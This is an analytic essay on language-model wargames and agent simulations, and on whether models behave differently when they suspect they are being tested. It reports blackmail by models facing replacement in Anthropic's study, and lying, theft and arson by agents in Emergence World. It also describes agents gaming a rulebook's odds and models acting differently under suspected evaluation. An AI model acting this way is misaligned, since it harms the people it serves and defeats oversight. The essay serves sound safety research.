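For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or academia and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis set in 2026, in which many small Chinese militia vessels confront an American carrier strike group near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities, in order, are to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

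The game has two moves. In the first, the team recommends when the ships may fire and whether they may use a new AI-enabled weapon, either to choose targets or to fire by itself. In the second, the president has used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire has caused Chinese casualties. The team then picks its response from a list that runs from diplomacy to invasion. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and whether China tried to escalate after the accident. A team's first move doesn't affect the second briefing, so the game needs no adjudicator and the study compares only the players.

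To simulate a team, the researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o the same briefing and descriptions of six players based on real participants' backgrounds. The model wrote the whole team's discussion and then the team's choices. They ran each setup for 80 games, ten for every combination of the three conditions.

GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, where a match means that the difference in how often they chose the action wasn't statistically significant. The count gives every action the same weight, so conducting domestic intelligence matters as much as firing at Chinese vessels. Choosing a stand-in by its number of matches would therefore favor GPT-3.5, even though it was more willing than the other two models to fire at the vessels and to let the AI weapon fire by itself.

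Some of the models' choices were less aggressive than the experts'. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets. After the accident, all three favoured a surge in defence production. GPT-3.5 also favoured calling up reservists, and GPT-4o favoured special operations.

Some of the detailed results differ between versions of the study. In a version with 107 experts in 21 teams, Lamparth and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 13 actions and GPT-4 on 8. In that version, the weapon's accuracy affected GPT-3.5's choices but the crew's training didn't. The larger version reports the opposite. Adding human players can't explain this reversal, because the test compares GPT-3.5 with itself under different conditions. The broad pattern of partial agreement between the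 models and the experts was more consistent across versions.

### Six advisers who never argue

Human teams argued about what to do, while the simulated players made short statements, rarely disagreed and mostly ignored the previous speaker. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". Telling the models that the players had to reach agreement through discussion didn't help.

Writing out a discussion first changed the models' decisions. The researchers scored each team by subtracting its number of de-escalatory actions from its number of aggressive ones. After writing a discussion, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became more aggressive and came closer to the experts' score. GPT-4o tended to exceed the experts' score as its discussions grew longer. All three models also chose more actions in total after a discussion, which took them further from the experts.

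Simulated officials who agree too readily are a particular problem when a wargame is meant to study how an AI agent acts. Suppose the agent proposes a strike. A real general might object that the target is next to a hospital, and the agent would have to drop the plan, answer the objection or conceal something. If nobody objects, the game will overstate how easily the agent gets its way. It might also miss deception, because the agent has no reason to deceive people who already agree.

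The simulated teams also switched from de-escalation to aggression more often than the expert teams did. After taking de-escalatory action in the first move, expert teams had a 65% chance of acting aggressively in the second, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. After an aggressive first move, the chance was at least 94% for every group. A cautious first move was therefore more useful for predicting the second move of a human team than that of most simulated teams.

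These models are now old, and the researchers expected more capable ones to hold better discussions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o already held better discussions than GPT-3.5. But GPT-4o matched the experts on fewer actions than GPT-3.5 did, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily imitate people better.

### Pacifists, sociopaths, doves and hawks

In one test, the researchers described every player on a team as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath. This made no significant difference to any model's choices in either move. If this result holds generally, an automated wargame can't show how an AI agent would deal differently with cautious and reckless leaders, because the simulated leaders would act alike.

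The developers of Snow Globe, the program for free-form wargames, dispute that this holds generally. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* simulates a quarrel between two nuclear-armed countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, over a province that has declared independence. A "dove" leader wants to avoid war at all costs, while a "hawk" puts the national goal first, even if that means starting a war. Each pairing of leaders was run 20 times, with one move covering a year. Armed conflict broke out in 1 run with two doves, 4 with a dove and a hawk, and 14 with two hawks.

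The increase from 4 wars to 14 is probably not due to chance, although the increase from 1 to 4 could easily be. But the instructions for the doves and hawks give them different goals, whereas "pacifist" and "sociopath" describe a character and leave the president's priorities unchanged. League and Dawson's border crisis had already suggested that objectives can strongly affect how models play. The Snow Globe result shows that a designer can produce a warlike leader by giving it a warlike goal. The test doesn't address the harder question of whether a model can infer from a leader's biography what that leader would do.

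### How Snow Globe decides what happens

In Snow Globe, an agent called the control runs the game. It keeps a history, a list of everything that has happened so far, and can give players incomplete copies if they shouldn't know everything. A turn goes as follows:

1. The control sends each player the history it is allowed to see, a description of its character and the question of what it will do.
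2. Each player writes a plan without seeing the others' plans. If the player is a team, each member writes a plan and a designated leader combines them.
3. The control gives all the plans to a language model with the instruction "Weave these plans into a cohesive narrative of what happens in the next month." The designer can change the length of time.
4. A further sentence, "Include unexpected consequences", asks for events that no player planned, such as a riot or a terrorist attack.
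5. The control adds the story to the history, and the next turn begins.

In the third step, the model writes a single passage that determines whether a plan succeeds, how the other side reacts and what else happens. This step uses no dice, rulebook or map.

In one sample game, both leaders are doves. Azuristan's president offers the breakaway province, Tyriana, investment and tax breaks if it stays. Crimsonia's premier supports Tyriana's independence but proposes talks and avoids sending troops. The control's story includes the talks and border security, then adds that several Tyrianan leaders have unexpectedly defected to Azuristan and that ethnic tension is flaring up in other regions. Nobody planned the defections, but they have changed the negotiations. The story doesn't mention the investment or tax breaks, so the president's most generous move has had no visible result.

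The developers report two common faults in the control's stories: they repeat material from earlier turns, and they depart from the players' plans, usually by making up new ones. The developers rightly defend invention in general, since a model that never made anything up couldn't write a plausible future. The control can invent events such as a riot, but inventing a player's orders can mislead researchers about what that player did. If it invents a secret order by Crimsonia's premier to arm the separatists, a researcher who reads only the story will blame the model playing the premier.

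### The same action, judged again

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how much such rulings vary. The preprint uses a scripted exercise from the Long Game Project, with which Epstein is affiliated. In the exercise, seven groups, including an AI company, investigators and a regulator, argue over what happened when AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Nine games supplied 378 actions. For each action, the player states the chance of success and gives arguments for and against. The adjudicator sets a target number and can add or subtract a few points based on the arguments. A roll of a 20-sided die then determines whether the action succeeds.

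Epstein kept the actions and the rolls fixed and changed only the adjudicator. The first method, the rulebook, uses a simple formula to turn the player's stated chance into the target. The second lets a language model adjust the rulebook's number within limits, and the third lets the model choose the number itself. Epstein also reran the models on the same actions to measure how often each gave inconsistent answers.

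| Judge | Outcomes changed when adjusting the rulebook's number | Outcomes changed when judging freely |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

A game in this exercise has 42 actions. A free judge that ruled on the same game again would reverse its rulings on about six of them, while a judge tied to the rulebook would reverse between one and three. Replacing Opus with Gemini changed only about 3 percentage points more outcomes than a repeat run did, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference. The judge was clearly less consistent when it had more freedom, so inconsistency may be a larger problem in Snow Globe, where the judge has even more freedom.

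When language models replace a rulebook as the judge, the changes in rulings are easy to overlook because they largely cancel out. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so total successes rose by only 8. A researcher who compared only the overall success rates would miss that the panel and the rulebook disagreed on roughly one action in nine. Such disagreements matter most when a conclusion depends on a few rulings. One of the exercise's published findings rests on 15 rulings, and most of the AI adjudicators changed how often it appeared.

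Consistency doesn't make a ruling correct, as Epstein stresses. The rulebook has an obvious weakness if an AI agent is playing, because the player's own estimate of the odds sets the roll needed. A player who claims a 60% chance must roll at least a 9, while one who claims 95% needs only a 2. An agent that worked this out could overstate its odds throughout the game. A free judge can reject an absurd claim but is less predictable.

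### One offer, two judges

Epstein deliberately kept the rulings from affecting later turns, because otherwise it would have been impossible to tell which changes came from the adjudicator. In a real automated game, rulings do affect later turns, and an invented example shows how much this can matter.

In the earlier example of the five Tessian surveyors in Orlund's jail, Tessia's AI agent secretly offers to pull its battalions back from the river if Orlund frees the surveyors within two days. The agent gives the offer a 60% chance of success, and the die shows 10. These numbers come from one of Epstein's examples, in which the same action succeeded under the rulebook but failed when Gemini judged it.

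A lenient judge sets the target at 9 and adds 2 for good arguments, so the offer succeeds with 12. On the next turn, Orlund frees the surveyors, and Tessia's agent withdraws one battalion and proposes joint patrols of the island. A turn later, Orlund's agent accepts, and the two sides argue about the patrol schedule. The researcher records Tessia's agent as a negotiator.

A harsh judge sets the target at 12 and adds nothing, so 10 isn't enough. The judge writes that somebody leaked the offer and Orlund's newspapers are calling it blackmail. On the next turn, Orlund moves artillery to the river, and Tessia's agent sends commandos to free the surveyors. Two policemen die in the raid. On the turn after that, Orlund's agent shells the battalions and Tessia's agent orders air strikes. The researcher records that Tessia's agent bombed its neighbour over five surveyors, though the agent, its instructions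 and its opening move were the same as before.

The agent did order the air strikes, so the harsh game is a valid possibility finding. The trouble starts with rates. Suppose this agent uses force in 5% of games after its offer succeeds and 60% after it fails. Under the lenient judge, any roll of 7 or more succeeds, which is a 70% chance. Under the harsh judge, only 12 or more will do, which is a 45% chance. The overall rate of force is then

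0.70 × 5% + 0.30 × 60% = 21.5% with the lenient judge, and

0.45 × 5% + 0.55 × 60% = 35.25% with the harsh one.

The difference of nearly 14 points does not come from the agent. A better experiment would save the game just before the ruling, run a hundred continuations from a ruling of success and a hundred from a ruling of failure, and report the two rates separately. The agent's response might also depend on how the failure is worded, for example if Orlund politely declined and suggested another meeting, so the researcher should test several versions.

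Models can also respond to the rules that determine consequences. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) tested seven models in a three-player game in which the only possible loss is elimination. It found that changing only the rule for allocating losses affected how the models played. The game is far simpler than a crisis, but its simplicity makes it easier to attribute the change in play to the rule.

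### Four companies, each played by its own model

A May 2026 simulation of the race to build AGI uses language models as both players and judges. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind and DeepSeek's model plays DeepSeek. Each turn represents a year, and the games so far have lasted three turns. The companies can exchange short messages, and each can take up to two actions a turn from a menu of seven, which includes buying computing power, lobbying its government and reducing a competitor's influence.

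Three juries, each made up of Claude, GPT and Gemini, judge the game. The first reads each player's reasoning and proposed actions before they take effect, and can send a proposal back if it breaks resource limits or doesn't fit the company's assigned values. After two failed revisions, the player loses its turn. The second jury scores how well the world is doing and how well each company behaved. The third updates the values of the United States and China, such as their risk tolerance. It takes the median of its members' views and limits any change to 5 points out of 100 a year.

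Early versions used weaker models as judges, which struggled with the arithmetic needed to enforce resource limits. Ordinary code would do this arithmetic more reliably. Taking the median of three judgments can limit the effect of one outlier, but it doesn't help if all three judges make the same mistake.

The first jury could also hide the behaviour that safety researchers most want to see. If a player proposes something alarming and the jury makes it revise the plan, the final record will look harmless, so the rejected proposals should count as evidence too. Deception between the companies can hardly appear, because in the current version the players are always truthful about their actions.

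Having each company's own model play that company in a wargame can show how the model acts when it has its maker's interests to look after. That would be useful to know if companies begin to rely on their own models for strategic advice. It is not a reliable guide to how the company itself would behave. Claude, for example, has no access to the private discussions of Anthropic's board, doesn't answer to investors and can't go bankrupt. It was also trained on a lot of public text about Anthropic, and its training may have biased it in the company's favour.

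To find out whether playing its own maker affects a model's behavior, the designers would have to rotate the models among the companies. Four games are enough for each of the four models to play each of the four companies once, though each arrangement would need many repetitions. If the company DeepSeek cooperates whichever model plays it, the cause is probably the briefing or the rules, but if DeepSeek's model cooperates whichever company it plays, the cause is probably the model. If a model behaves unusually only when it plays its own maker, that would be evidence of special loyalty, or perhaps special caution.

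The early results show why this is necessary. DeepSeek's model repeatedly became more transparent and more democratic than its assigned values implied. The designers don't know why, but they suspect that the structure of the simulation may encourage good behaviour. Claude improved most relative to its starting position, but it also sits on every jury. Epstein cites earlier research in which AI judges favoured their own text, and did so more strongly the better they could recognise it. The starting positions are also uncertain, because the companies' initial values came from language models, with some adjustments by hand. Removing each model from the jury that scores its own company would be an easy first check.

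The players also changed their strategies to suit the scoring. They scored higher for honest messages and restraint in the race for computing power when the designers gave more weight to alignment, meaning good behaviour as the jury sees it, and higher for acquiring resources when the designers gave more weight to those. A cooperative game may therefore show only that the models can follow a scoring rule. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports a related effect on models' judgements about war, so it would be worth running the race without telling the players that anybody is scoring their alignment.

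### What the builders can say in reply

These problems fit Matlin's view that open-ended wargames can expose an AI agent's failures but can't serve as a safety case. If an agent orders an attack on a hospital, a person can read the record and check whether the agent knew what the target was, had alternatives and really gave the order. This check would often reveal a mistake by the judge. If the agent behaves well in every game, there is no single event to check. The agent may be safe, but the simulated cabinet might never have put it under pressure, or the judge might have kept rewarding its first offer.

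People who build and promote these systems have a good answer to part of this criticism, which is that human wargames also use people who pretend to be somebody else, and human adjudicators also shape the result. Epstein quotes the wargaming expert Stephen Downes-Martin, who calls the adjudicator the dominant player. A machine judge is easier to test for consistency than a person, because it can rule on the same action a hundred times without remembering its earlier answers. Nobody knows how many of the rulings in a typical human game would come out the same if they were repeated this way.

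CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* says that neither games nor most analysts can predict the future, but that games are useful for showing trade-offs and for thinking about unlikely events with terrible consequences. Snow Globe's developers similarly warn against trusting the raw probabilities from their simulated hawks and doves, but argue that repeated games can show how a leader's policies or personality affect the outcome.

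This defence is convincing when the games are used to look for problems and to compare conditions under the same judge. It is less convincing when they are used to estimate how likely a disaster is, particularly in Snow Globe, where surprises are common because the prompt requires them.

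## Five simulated towns run by AI agents

In Emergence World, ten AI agents live in each virtual town. Fixed rules determine most of the consequences of their actions, and there is no simulated cabinet to persuade. Emergence AI, a New York company, published the first results in May 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast each controlled all ten agents in one town, and a fifth town had a mixture of all four models. Each town had far fewer agents than Light Society's billion, but a language model made every decision.

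Fortune (2026) presented the towns as worlds run by different AIs. IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days* reported that a viral video said Grok "killed everyone". The company claimed that Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town but committed some in the mixed one.

### Earning a living

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the company's full paper, describes the towns in detail. Every agent has a personality, a memory and a role, such as explorer or conflict mediator. Agents act by calling tools. There are more than 120, including ones for walking, sending messages, writing blog posts and voting. Some tools work only in certain places, so an agent has to go to the library to do research. The weather matches New York's, and agents can read real news.

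Each agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, and each agent starts with three. Every few days the agents present their achievements and vote on who should get a grant of more credits. An agent that is down to its last credit can work for a grant, beg other agents for credits or steal them. A proposal takes effect if 70% of the agents support it, and the only other way an agent can die is through a proposal to delete it.

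### What counted as a crime

Gizmodo noticed in May that the company hadn't defined "crime". Akkil and colleagues later explained that they counted successful punches, thefts and arsons, each of which has its own tool. They didn't count failed attempts or lies, although the rules also prohibited deception. A thief takes up to ten credits, and the victim knows who did it. A burning building stays closed for four hours.

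The designers included these tools to create moral dilemmas, and labelled all three acts as criminal. But some of their instructions encourage or permit such behaviour. Besides energy, agents must maintain their "influence", and the prompt lists punching and intimidating others as ways to do this, just before warning that violence is criminal. According to its description, the arson tool should be used "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". The conflict mediator's job is to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations.

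An agent that punches its neighbour may therefore be following its instructions. Every town had the same instructions, so they can't by themselves explain why the towns differed, but they probably increased crime in some of them. The prompt also describes the town as "an agent civilization", which gave the models good reason to think it was artificial. That may have affected how seriously they took its laws.

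### Crimes, deaths and votes

The crime figures in this table come from Emergence AI's May report, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the proposal counts for the Grok and mixed towns come from IBTimes UK.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini | 683 | 10 | 55–85% of votes in favour |
| Grok | 183 | 0, after about 4 days | 10 proposals, 80% approved |
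| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within 7 days | No votes cast |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 59 proposals, 37% rejected |

The viral video was wrong about how Grok's agents died. Punches don't kill in this simulation, so every death came from a lack of energy or from a vote. Crime may have contributed, because a robbed agent has fewer credits for recharging and an agent whose home is on fire can't recharge there. But the Gemini town had no deaths despite having nearly four times as many crimes as Grok's. GPT-5-mini's agents all died because they neglected to do what they needed to survive, and their town had only two crimes.

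Emergence AI describes the Claude town's voting as a rubber stamp, which may be too harsh. A proposal passed automatically once it had 70% support. The proposer counted as a supporter without voting, so in a town of ten, six yes votes were enough. The Claude town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, which suggests that most votes closed after six agents had voted yes, possibly before the other three could vote no.

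The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. Typically, an agent told several others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless somebody sent it one, when the town's ledger showed that it still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such messages in the Claude town, 7 in the mixed town, 4 in the Grok town and 3 in the Gemini town. The Grok town lasted only four days, so its rate of about one a day was close to the Claude town's. Each message was counted separately, so an agent that told the same lie to five neighbours added five to the total.

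They found these lies by having a language model flag suspicious actions and then checking the flags against the records. Only 12 of the 28 flags in the mixed town were correct. In some of the false alarms, the model had flagged an agent's truthful report of a theft or a fire as a fabrication.

### The Claude agent that stole

Emergence AI wrote in May that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed town. It suggested that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers, which the paper calls normative drift.

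All of these acts came from one agent, Kade, in a single episode. Flora, an agent running on Gemini, had been setting fire to buildings for days. On day 10, after Flora had burned Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. Kade committed no other violations in 4,122 actions, and the town's other Claude agent, Lovely, committed none at all. Only the two thefts count as crimes under the paper's definition; the threat does not.

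This shows that a Claude agent can break a rule it knows about when another agent keeps destroying its property. It is weak evidence that Kade learned a norm, because Kade took credits only from the agent that had wronged it and didn't start burning buildings, as Flora did. Nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude town, so Kade could have had the same disposition to retaliate there without anything triggering it.

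The difference between the towns could also be due to chance. In the Claude town, the agent with Kade's name and role took 1,826 actions without a violation. If it had been as prone to violations as Kade was in the mixed town, it would have had a 26% chance of committing none. That chance rises to 64% if Kade's three violations are counted as one episode, which is more realistic.

Pressure is another possible explanation for the theft. In a University of Maryland simulator with thousands of scenarios, agents treated safety measures as obstacles when the pressure rose, according to UMIACS, the university's computing institute. If pressure has the same effect in the towns, an agent that needs credits would be expected to steal whether or not it has seen anyone else do so.

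Researchers could test these explanations against each other, because the platform saves the complete state of the town. They could go back to just before the first fire at Kade's home and run the following days a hundred times in each of four versions. In the first, Flora burns Kade's home. In the second, Flora burns only other agents' homes and Kade hears about it. In the third, lightning destroys Kade's home, and in the fourth, nothing burns. If Kade is learning a norm, it should sometimes steal after merely hearing about Flora's crimes, and its victims should include agents that did nothing to it. If Kade is retaliating, it should steal only in the first version and only from Flora. If the cause is pressure, Kade should also steal after the lightning.

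### Whether the others calmed Grok down

Akkil and colleagues also see influence in the other direction. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one, and the paper attributes the difference to a law-abiding majority around them. This difference is much larger than Claude's and is unlikely to come from chance in individual actions.

Comparing all ten agents in the Grok town with the three Grok agents in the mixed town mixes the effect of the neighbours with the effect of the roles, because the two groups had different mixes of jobs. In the Grok town, the violence began when Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, punched Anchor, the conflict mediator, and Anchor punched back. About an hour later, Flora, the resource strategist, robbed Anchor. In the mixed town, Grok still played Blackbox, but Gemini played Anchor and Flora. The paper does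 show that the model matters, since Kade's role produced violations in 3.6% of actions when Grok played it and 0.07% when Claude did. To show that the neighbours matter, one would compare Grok's Blackbox in the two towns and rotate the models among the roles over several runs.

The two claims also describe the same town inconsistently. The paper attributes Grok's improvement to a majority that mostly obeyed the rules, but elsewhere it praises the Claude pair for continuing its research among a "high-violation majority". The paper's own figures fit the first description better, since two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations that it attributes to individual agents.

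That total of 237 is hard to reconcile with the 352 crimes in the May report. The paper also attributes 28 arsons to Flora in one place and 56 in another. Some of the gaps may come from failed attempts, duplicate records or intimidation. The paper's definition of crime excludes intimidation, but its breakdown by agent includes it for Kade. The full record of tool calls should resolve these discrepancies, but in June 2026 Emergence AI's *Emergence World* page on GitHub still listed it as "coming soon".

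Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off. The May report points to a simple reason, that seven of the agents had died, while Akkil and colleagues raise the more complicated possibility that the agents had developed some restraint. One of the dead was apparently Mira, one of the town's two main offenders, which cast the deciding vote for its own removal and described this in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Losing Mira would have reduced crime even if no other agent changed its behaviour.

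### One published run per town

Emergence AI ran each town "several times" but published only one run of each, chosen as representative. It reports that the numbers varied between runs while the overall character of each town stayed the same. Repeating the runs is better than running each town once, but readers can't check this claim because Emergence AI doesn't give the number of runs or the results of the unpublished ones. It also assigned the labels for each town's character itself.

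The number of runs matters a lot. Suppose two models are equally likely to let their towns die out, and exactly half of the towns across both models do. The chance that all the extinctions fall on the first model is 1 in 6 with two runs per model, 1 in 20 with three, and 1 in 252 with five. Ten agents in one town don't count as ten runs, because one early quarrel can affect all of them. The company's assurance also covers only the broad outcome. The company didn't say whether a Claude agent stole in every mixed town or only in the one it published.

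The company reported a second season in September 2026, which provides a partial check on the first. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* describes eight towns with newer and mostly larger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The Grok town, now running on Grok 4.3, again died out on day four. This makes it less likely that the first collapse was a fluke, although the matching date may partly reflect how fast energy runs out when agents don't earn credits.

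The paper doesn't claim to rank the models, with good reason. Three of the four were "Fast", "Flash" or "mini" versions, chosen to save money. Grok also ran in its non-reasoning mode, so it couldn't think at length before acting. The Grok town might have lasted longer if it could.

They are less cautious about the lesson for the industry. The May report concludes that training alone can't reliably constrain agents and that "formally verified safety architectures" must become a foundation of autonomous AI. These architectures use separate software to check each action and block forbidden ones, regardless of the model's output. This is sensible for actions as easy to define as arson, but none of the five towns tested it, because the designers deliberately left the arson tool available. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers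 in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes it as a startup that helps small businesses build AI applications. According to JDN's *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026), its chief executive, Satya Nitta, founded it to develop trustworthy autonomous AI.

The OECD nevertheless listed the result in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, as *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), although the arson happened only in the simulation.

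### What takes more than a day to appear

The researchers told Live Science (*AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*) that the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct traits. The Grok town is a poor example of this, because an agent threw the first punch within hours and five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day. A one-day test would have caught this behavior.

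The lies in the Claude town are a much better example. The classifier flagged no messages there in the first nine days and 29 after that. Eleven of these came from experiments in which agents openly planned to spread a false claim and see who believed it, but the other 18 were the false pleas for credits. Someone who tested the same town for only a week would have called it honest. It is unclear why the lying began so late. Credits may have become scarcer, or one agent's success may have encouraged the rest. The ledger could help distinguish between these explanations.

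Neglect also takes time to do damage. GPT-5-mini's agents would have looked harmless in a short safety test because they committed almost no crime. Their failure to earn and spend credits became fatal only after days. An agent that runs a company's servers could fail the same way if it handled every request politely but let the disk fill up.

Habits can also spread between agents. In the second season, one agent began to repeat the phrase "ledger remembers who", a warning that nothing goes unpunished, and the agents used it almost 5,000 times in 16 days. La Nación reports that researchers couldn't understand up to 55% of messages in the Gemini town, about 50% in the GPT town and over 40% in the Claude town, compared with under 5% most of the time in the towns that ran on Qwen and Mistral. The spread of new phrases is more convincing evidence of social influence than Kade's thefts, because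 a new phrase has an origin and its path from agent to agent is on record. But ten copies of one model may tend to use the same phrases anyway. The mixed town is therefore a better place to look for influence, and agents there used "cold read" 1,472 times to mean an independent check.

The Bulgarian article *Нова притеснителна симулация* reports that Nitta sees clear evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent, though he says he doesn't know why they communicate this way. Jargon alone doesn't show an intention to hide anything. Doctors and sailors also become hard to follow, mostly because short words save time among people who share a context. The evidence of concealment would be stronger if the messages became obscure mainly when the agents discussed something forbidden.

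Conditions are hard to keep constant in long runs. AI Village, a project whose agents have pursued real-world goals since April 2025, offers researchers thousands of hours of records. It also warns them about changes to the software around the agents, since an agent that behaves differently in month six may just have a new prompt or memory system.

Repeating the runs would be expensive but feasible. The second season used nearly 50 billion tokens, which would cost about $100,000 at the price assumed earlier of $2 per million. Running all eight towns twenty times would cost about $2 million. Replaying only the days around a single event, such as the fires at Kade's home, would cost far less and do more to explain why the agent stole.

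## Whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test

The models in both Payne's crisis game and Emergence World had clues that the setting was artificial. If a model recognises a test and behaves differently than it would in real use, the experiment measures only how it behaves in experiments. The most ambitious proposal for avoiding this evaluation awareness is to raise the AI in a world where nobody has heard of AI.

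### A world without computers

*Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) calls such a world a "simbox", short for simulation sandbox. Its inhabitants are AI agents that grow up inside it and know nothing about our world. The simplest simbox would be a text adventure in which a language model describes what happens. Later ones might look like Minecraft and eventually like reality, though usually with magic in place of technology. Mastering the magic would show how inventive an agent is, and some spells could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

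The designers steer the agents into situations where one agent's choice matters a lot to others. A panel of people scores each choice by how well it served the others. The designers also train a simpler AI to predict the panel's scores, so it can judge many more cases. The agents never see the scores, so they can't learn to please the judges.

In the most elaborate test, one agent gains power over its whole world. It can give up its own life to bring all the other agents back, or it can keep its power forever while they stay dead. The designers could also run several worlds, copy the losers out of them and let them choose which winner's world to live in. If many losers choose the same world, its winner has probably treated others well.

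A simbox would mainly test designs for AI systems, not individual agents. If ten designs were each run in fifty worlds, the designers could compare how often each design produced a generous winner. Cannell guessed that an early human-level AI would need 100 to 1,000 high-end graphics processors, so a simbox is one of the few proposals for studying how AI systems behave that would need a supercomputer.

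Cannell thinks religion is a larger difficulty than escape. An agent that expects a god to reward kindness has a selfish reason to be kind, and the judges can't tell whether it would stay kind without that belief. So the designers have to write religions without divine judgement. *A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier*, a shorter proposal for a simbox, includes a sample scripture in which an indifferent god looks at the world once every 500 years.

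The obvious objection is that a very capable AI would notice that its world is fake. If Anyone Builds It's *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online material for a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, lists some signs that a world is real. Reality is large and detailed enough to explain where the AI came from, and it contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run. If a superhuman AI makes a clever trade on the stock market, a billion human-level trades may follow within a day, which would be hard to fake. The argument is against a different plan, in which developers keep a working AI unsure whether the real world is real. But an AI could also suspect a simulation if these signs were missing, for example if its world were too small to have produced it.

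Cannell replies that an agent in a simbox wouldn't look for such clues, because it would have no concept of computation or simulation and no other world to compare with its own. Even a genius raised in a village in 400 BC would at best have become a Plato. This is a good answer to the fear that agents would work out how to hack their way out, but a weaker answer to the concern that they might suspect somebody is watching. Many ancient people believed that a god was judging them without having any concept of computers.

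Even a test in a perfect simbox would differ from real use. An agent that passed would have to learn about our world before it could work here, and would then discover that its whole life had been a test. The shorter proposal lists several ways this could go wrong. For example, the agent might lose the faith that had kept it kind, or want revenge for the agents the designers deleted.

### What Claude did when it called the scenario real

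Today's language models have already learned about computers and safety tests from their training text, so they can't enter a simbox ignorant of either. Researchers therefore need to find out how much a model's behavior changes when it suspects a test. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study of whether models would turn against the company they work for, includes an early attempt to measure this.

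The model plays Alex, an AI that oversees a fictional company's email. It learns from the emails that an executive called Kyle will replace it later that day, and that he is having an affair. In the main version, Alex also has instructions to serve American interests, a goal that neither Kyle nor the replacement model shares. Other emails imply that persuasion has failed and that Alex can't reach anyone senior to Kyle in time, so blackmail looks like the only way to stop him.

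Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed him. A direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude's rate from 96% to 37%. The results are strong evidence that these models can resort to blackmail, but the rates are a poor guide to how often they would in ordinary use. Anthropic had repeatedly revised the scenario to make two Claude models misbehave, and it doesn't expect such situations to be common.

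In a further experiment, Anthropic added a notice to the prompt. It told Claude Opus 4 that it was either in an evaluation or in a real deployment, and that it should think about which before doing anything else. Over 500 runs, Claude's conclusions and actions were as follows:

| What Claude wrote | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario is real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| It is an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
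| Neither | 13.8% | Not given |

Claude blackmailed Kyle about eight times as often when it called the scenario real as when it called it a test. This doesn't show that the belief caused the blackmail, because Claude formed the belief itself rather than being assigned it by Anthropic. Whatever led Claude to conclude that the scenario was real may also have led it to blackmail.

Suppose, for example, that Claude reasons carefully in half the runs and hastily in the other half. In the careful runs, it calls the scenario a test 85% of the time and resorts to blackmail 5% of the time. In the hasty runs, it calls the scenario a test 40% of the time and resorts to blackmail 60% of the time. Assume that, within each group, Claude's belief about whether it is being tested has no effect on whether it blackmails. The blackmail rate would still be 49% in the runs where Claude called the scenario real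 and 23% in the others, because most of the "real" runs would be hasty. Claude might also decide on blackmail first and then call the situation real to justify it. And what a model writes about its beliefs may not match what drives its behaviour, which is why Anthropic says it can't be sure of any conclusion here.

The effect of the notice is easier to interpret, because Anthropic chose when to include it. Without it, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 86% of runs when it faced only replacement and 96% when its goals also conflicted with the company's. With the notice, the rate was at most 30%, even counting every run in the "neither" row as blackmail. If the rest of the prompt was the same, the notice made Claude blackmail Kyle much less often. But the notice both raised the possibility of a test and made Claude stop and think. Asking Claude to think for just as long about something unrelated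 to testing would help to separate these effects.

### Measuring the suspicion

Researchers can ask a model whether it is looking at a test, search its written reasoning for remarks about testing, or examine its internal activity. These methods can produce very different results for the same model.

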